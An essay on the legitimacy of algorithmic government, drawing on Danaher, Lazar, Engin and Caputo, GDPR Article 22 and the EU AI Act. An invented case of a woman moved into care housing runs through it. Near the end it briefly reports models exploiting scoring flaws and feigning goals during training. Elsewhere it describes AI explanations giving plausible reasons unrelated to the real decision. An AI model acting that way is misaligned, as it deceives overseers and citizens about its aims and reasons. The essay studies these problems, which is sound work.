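Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, separates this problem from the more familiar worry that governments and companies collect people's data in secret. A system could use only data that people had willingly handed over, and its reasoning could still be too complex for them to follow. His argument goes like this:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
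2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports premise 1 with a mixed view of legitimacy, on which both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural view would leave no grounds for criticizing a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions. He thinks a taxpayer must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Knowing that the system does this isn't enough, though he doesn't require citizens to follow every step of the calculation.

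Danaher illustrates premise 2 with an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to whichever shelf has space. Books end up beside kitchenware, and workers can't find anything without directions from the software. They know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't follow how the system achieves it. Danaher expects something similar in government, for three reasons. Companies and agencies keep many algorithms secret. Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. And each new program runs on top of many older ones, so understanding one of them isn't enough to understand the result.

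Human government is often hard to understand too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American officials recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation to change one number, the limit for fine particles in the air. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts to interpret such decisions, but considers this a compromise that algorithms could make worse.

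Caputo thinks AI could instead make government easier to understand. A legislator could ask a language model which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and how the conclusion would change if the agency put a different value on a life. If he is right, the truth of premise 2 depends on whether governments use AI to explain their decisions or only to make them.

Danaher doesn't conclude that people should dismantle the systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns of evasion that people miss. Algorithms might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from their prejudices, although Danaher warns that programmers can build the same prejudices into the code. He therefore looks for ways to keep both the benefits and public participation, and finds a problem with each:

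- **Human review.** Nobody can properly review a system that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, they become a new ruling elite.
- **Better brains.** Drugs or implants might one day improve people's reasoning, but modest improvements wouldn't enable anyone to follow a calculation with billions of parts.
- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens can record officials with their own cameras and devices, but a recording doesn't explain an algorithm.
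- **Partnership with machines.** People could use AI assistants to interpret the government's systems, or even merge with computers. But the people who did best in human–computer chess teams were often those who deferred to the computer, so an assistant might leave its user less involved.

He thinks a combination of legally required review and enhancement might work, but doubts that it will arrive in time.

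An AI assistant is more practical now than it was in 2016. Caputo describes a system that would tell someone why an agency had refused her benefits, what further evidence would help, and how long she had to appeal. That could make it much easier for her to challenge the decision, even if she never understood the agency's software. But she would need some reason to trust the assistant, especially if the agency supplied it.

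### Volkov's objection and the grounds that remain

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. For example, a minister who refuses to explain why she closed a hospital fails to give citizens an account she owes them. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties. Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that the case against algocracy needs new grounds.

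One possible ground is that the people who exercise power through the system, whom Stone and Mittelstadt emphasise, still have duties. A minister who lets software close the hospital and can't explain why has failed citizens just as she would have by keeping her own reasons secret. This seems a good answer for every system that officials can still switch off. If they could no longer switch it off, they might have breached their duties by giving up control, but it would be harder to say whom citizens could hold to account afterwards.

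Equality is another ground, because an algorithm can give a few people power over a great many. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many American courts consult it when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of places. Previously, a person could have had such wide influence only through legislatures and courts.

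Algorithms could also remove a check on bad rulers. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and sometimes resist. If the city orders a driver to take a weeping woman from her house, he may refuse, and enough refusals would stop the policy. When software sends out the orders and cancels tenancies, fewer people have the chance to refuse. But officials can also obstruct good policies, as some did when courts ordered American schools to desegregate. Human resistance is therefore most valuable when a government has gone badly wrong.

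### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the people who use algorithms to exercise power, so his argument doesn't depend on whether software has duties. He thinks that people who hold power over others generally have to meet three standards. They must use it for justified ends, keep within proper limits and procedures, and have a right to hold it. In a democracy, that right usually comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power.

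Lazar's *publicity requirement* is that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether power meets the last two standards. Meeting them isn't enough. Suppose a town uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a woman to pick up a crisp packet she didn't drop. He really is a constable, but he can't prove it. Lazar doubts that the order gives her any reason to obey.

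He compares authorisation with consent. A patient's consent counts for little if she doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and she must be able to withdraw it. Similarly, a referendum that handed power to an algorithm would be weak authorisation if voters couldn't find out what the algorithm was doing, because they would have no good basis for deciding whether to keep it. A vote to hand over power for ever would be even weaker authorisation, particularly for people who were too young to take part.

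To meet the requirement, the city would have to be able to explain several things about its relocation system:

- which rule it applies, and who approved that rule
- what data it uses, and whether the city may properly use them
- whether it treats residents alike when they differ only in something irrelevant, such as race
- whether a tiny change in a resident's file would reverse the result
- who is responsible if it goes wrong

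Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community and need only be able to provide them when asked, so the city doesn't have to send every resident a full account of her case. He also allows that a sufficiently important goal can sometimes justify power that falls short of these standards.

Lazar also argues that a community governs itself less fully if it doesn't understand the reasons behind its decisions. He imagines a man who follows his horoscope in everything and happens to do well. The man seems less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are good. But horoscopes have no record of success. A community might govern itself perfectly well using flood forecasts it couldn't understand in detail, if it had tested them and decided what to do with them.

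### When a system explains itself too well

A language model can produce an explanation for anyone who asks, which might seem to satisfy Lazar easily. Suppose Edith receives a clear, polite letter from the city's system saying that it chose her for care housing because she fell twice last winter. She feels that she understands the decision.

Lazar holds that feeling one understands isn't enough, since followers of conspiracy theories feel it too. Caputo warns that AI systems can generate plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions. He suggests checking each claim against the record and testing how the system treats similar cases. An auditor could do this by altering Edith's file and running the system again. The results might be:

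| Version of Edith's file | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two falls, district where home visits are expensive | Move |
| No falls, same district | Move |
| Two falls, district where home visits are cheap | Stay |

In this invented test, the result stays the same when Edith's falls are removed but reverses when the cost of home visits is changed. The letter is at best badly incomplete, and Edith would have wasted her appeal by arguing about her falls.

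Changing one fact at a time can mislead the auditor. If the system moved anyone who had fallen twice or was over 80, deleting Edith's falls would make no difference, even though falls matter to the rule. Testing many combinations of facts for many residents would reveal this. Researchers are also trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal activity, but Caputo acknowledges that their methods still give limited insight into large models.

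Officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, sometimes without knowing it. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements. An auditor can run Edith's case through software hundreds of times with one detail changed, but can't make an official forget her and decide again. So an algorithm could be easier to check than a person. The city would have to let independent auditors run the tests and publish the results in a form that a competent citizen could follow. Without such tests, the letter doesn't meet Lazar's requirement, even if it is well written.

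### Decisions that a human must answer for

Some people think a system should never make certain decisions, even if everyone can understand it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers lack the compassion and wisdom such decisions need. That argument weakens if machines come to decide as well as a wise and compassionate person would.

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) defend a limit that applies however good the machine is. They call it the *non-delegable core*, an idea Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced in 2025. It covers government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A forced move into care housing arguably involves all four. The UAE's rule against letting agents decide matters of livelihood sets a similar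 limit.

Engin and colleagues base the limit on accountability. Engineers can log an algorithm's outputs and inspect how it works, but nobody can punish it or vote it out. For decisions in the core, they hold that a human who can bear responsibility must take part in deciding, not just review a sample of results later. They don't think a second AI checking the first would be enough, because there would still be nobody to take responsibility.

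One objection is that it is enough for humans to write the rules. If an elected council writes a rule and software applies it, the council has made the decision and voters can blame the council. This seems right about speed cameras. The council sets the limit and the fine, the camera measures the speed, and a driver who thinks the limit is too low knows to complain to the council.

Engin and colleagues reply that the core consists of decisions that no rule written in advance can adequately settle. Suppose the city's rule doesn't mention bereavement, and Edith's sister dies the day before the van is due. The software sends the van anyway. The council never decided that a woman should lose her home the day after her sister's death, because it never considered the possibility.

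This is a good reply about cases like Edith's, but it doesn't cover everything on their list. A speeding fine is coercive, yet a simple rule can settle almost every case. So coercion alone seems too broad a reason to require a human decision each time.

Authorship also means less when the software interprets the rule. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), a discussion paper from a Max Planck Institute, describes an experiment in which Engel and colleagues gave four language models variants of the trolley problem. In the footbridge case, Claude's answers leaned strongly against sacrificing one person for five, while those of Gemini, Llama and Mistral leaned towards it. The researchers then told the models to follow duty, follow utilitarian principles, or balance the two. Gemini's answers changed readily, Llama's barely changed, and Claude's were hard to shift towards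 utilitarian reasoning. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But a council that writes "balance safety against independence" can't assume that a model will strike the balance the council intended.

A supplier might change that balance by updating the model, even if the council's wording stayed the same. Caputo proposes that some updates should count legally as amendments to the rule, so that an agency must hold a new public process before adopting them.

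Another objection is that ministers take responsibility for thousands of decisions they never see, so a minister could presumably do the same for a machine's decisions and agree to resign if it made serious mistakes. That would give citizens someone to remove from office, which is valuable, but it wouldn't provide the equally necessary power to stop a mistake before it does harm. On the morning the van arrives, Edith needs a person who can hear about her sister and send the van away.

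Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee either of them. If one official had to approve 700 relocation orders in a seven-hour day, she would have 36 seconds for each. Engin and colleagues also describe an *accountability–capability paradox*: as a system improves, people feel more pressure to defer to it and are less able to find fault with its decisions. Caputo suggests recording how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take, and requiring them to write down their own reasons in the most serious cases. If the official approved all 700 orders and independent checks suggested that 140 were wrong, her review would clearly not be working.

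Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss harm that appears only across many of them. Removing millions of posts from a social network can change what people in a country can discuss, even if few of the removals matter much on their own. Engin and colleagues therefore want people to monitor the overall pattern in such cases and have the power to correct it.

### Trade-offs that competence cannot settle

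Caputo uses American administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, to examine the limits of automation. He distinguishes routine cases decided under fairly definite criteria, such as disability benefit claims, from technical rules, such as air quality standards. A third kind of decision involves conflicts between values, such as how much drug safety to give up so that patients can get new medicines sooner. Reasonable people can agree on the science and still disagree about such decisions.

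He uses the term *value laundering* for hiding such a choice inside an AI system, so that a political decision looks like a technical result. He thinks these choices should go through democratic processes, and that agencies should have to state which choices their systems contain and how those choices were made. If he is right, making a system more competent doesn't remove the need for democratic authorisation.

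A defender of algocracy could reply that a good enough system would predict what voters would choose after careful discussion. A legislature might find the prediction useful, but the voters still wouldn't have made the choice. They might also want to change their minds, or find during a real discussion that they prefer an option nobody had given the system.

Caputo makes a significant concession to supporters of AI. He thinks government agencies could drop some of their paperwork if researchers could reliably verify that an AI system was *aligned* with a statute, meaning that it pursued the goals the statute sets. Much of this paperwork exists because courts and legislatures can't see whether officials are pursuing the law's goals. With a verifiably aligned system, overseers could concentrate on whether it was achieving those goals.

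He notes that alignment methods are still unreliable. For instance, models sometimes exploit flaws in how developers score them, or behave during training as if they had goals they don't have. Even with reliable alignment, he would keep some procedures. A public hearing can reveal mistakes, but it also lets people take part in decisions that affect them, and they would still want that if the system made no mistakes. Someone also has to choose the goals, since a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad law.

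Caputo would let AI systems audit one another, because most of the millions of decisions that agencies make each year would otherwise get no review. This is compatible with what Engin and colleagues say about accountability, as long as nobody holds the auditing system responsible for the decisions. Software can find the 50 strangest cases in a million, and an official can then decide them and take responsibility.

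### Four roles for an algorithm

Whether an algorithm's power is legitimate depends a great deal on its role. In the relocation case, it could have any of these:

| Role | What happens to Edith | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing | The system sends her a forecast | Edith |
| Recommending | The system advises the city to move her, and an official decides | The official |
| Deciding with appeal | The system orders the move, but she can appeal to a person | The person who hears the appeal |
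| Deciding without appeal | The system orders the move, and nobody may reverse it | The system |

When the system only informs Edith, it has no authority over her, so most of the objections don't apply. The city should still let outsiders check the forecast and explain what the forecast leaves out, because a one-sided forecast can mislead her into a choice she wouldn't otherwise make.

A recommendation is usually acceptable if the official can judge it for herself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but not treat them as decisive. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a system can remain an adviser rather than the decision-maker while it is only modestly more capable than people, because judges can still form their own view. If the system were so far ahead that a judge had no basis for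 disagreeing, her approval would add little. The city could reduce this danger by requiring officials to record their own view of each case before seeing the system's.

Letting a system make decisions that people can appeal suits simple, frequent decisions that are easy to reverse. A city could reasonably let software issue bus passes to everyone over 65 and have a clerk deal with complaints. The main weakness is that many people don't appeal. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong. If only a fifth of the 500 people affected appeal, 400 mistakes remain even if every appeal succeeds. Subpostmasters and Robodebt claimants could also object, but they had to disprove the computer's records. A fair appeal requires the authority to prove its case and show the person the evidence against them. For a serious decision, the authority should also wait for the result of the appeal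 before acting, because winning would do little for Edith if her house had already been sold.

Most of the arguments count against giving a system final authority over anything important. Nobody could correct it in cases its designers hadn't foreseen, and people who lost their homes or benefits would have no one to appeal to. Yet machines already make some decisions without appeal, and few people mind. Engel points out that traffic lights long ago replaced police officers at junctions. A driver can't argue with a red light, but the rule is simple and public, obeying it takes her a minute, and she can ask the council to change the timing. A railway may also let a computer stop every train as soon as it detects an earthquake, because there is no time to ask anyone. In both examples, people authorised the system in advance and can examine and change it afterwards.

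The driver's duty to stop at a traffic light comes from the law, and the legislature that made the law is answerable for it. It would therefore be misleading to say that the light has authority over her. The same is true of software that issues bus passes. An algorithm can do part of the work of a legitimate authority, but none of these arguments gives a reason to think it could be one independently of the people who authorised it.

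Human involvement isn't enough for legitimacy either. An official who studied Edith's case for a week, explained the reasons honestly and accepted full responsibility would still be forcing a competent woman out of her home for her own good.

### European law on automated decisions

A 1995 European directive on data protection gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by computer. The current version of that right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

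An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, she must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so it gives governments more freedom than companies.

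Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it can apply to a system that only makes recommendations. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A city therefore couldn't safely assume that it had avoided Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the system recommended.

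The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits and services. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The Act mentions the danger of relying too much on the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

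These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as public benefits, employment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Neither law forbids giving algorithms a large part in public decisions. Both mainly target decisions that no human can correct, and the arguments against algocracy are strongest for those decisions. But a right to human intervention protects people little if the human has only 36 seconds to intervene, so the strength of that protection depends heavily on how regulators and courts interpret words such as "competence" and "authority".

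### Public attitudes to machine decisions

In early experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often went back to human judgement, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. According to Engel, more recent research shows that attitudes depend on context and on how the system is designed. He cites 2026 work by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, which found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer and can narrow the gap between how people see human and AI decisions.

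This finding is encouraging if the reasons are true. But a letter with false information about Edith's falls might also make the decision seem fairer to her, which is one reason perceived fairness can't show that a system is legitimate.

Engel also describes an experiment he and two colleagues published in 2024 on why people value having a say. The participants, mostly students, earned money through a tedious task and had to pay 30% of it as a tax. The experimenters chose ten organisations so that most participants would like some and dislike others. By default, a random draw decided which one received the tax. Participants could pay to switch to a system in which votes had some influence, for example one that divided the money in proportion to the votes.

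The more influence participants could have, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most participants correctly expected others to vote for organisations that they themselves found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that people had wanted a say mainly to get the money where they wanted it to go. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for *input legitimacy*, which comes from people's participation, over *output legitimacy*, which comes from good results.

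The experiment involved no AI, so it is only indirect evidence about algocracy. It suggests that some people might give up their say if a machine reliably produced the results they wanted. But the participants were choosing where a small tax would go, and they might care more about having a say over their homes or their freedom. The experiment also measured what people value, which is different from what a government owes them.

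In 2026 a Johns Hopkins survey asked more than 2,000 Americans about a right to deal with a human instead of a machine. The survey can measure how much people want that right, but even unanimous support wouldn't prove that every automated decision was illegitimate. Widespread indifference also wouldn't make it permissible to let software evict someone without appeal, since people may accept a system just because it has only ruled against others.

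Public attitudes are still relevant to what governments should do. If most citizens want to be able to speak to a person, that is a good reason for a legislature to give them that right, even if machines make fewer mistakes. Citizens may prefer a human hearing even if it means more mistakes or higher taxes, and a democratic government can give them that choice.
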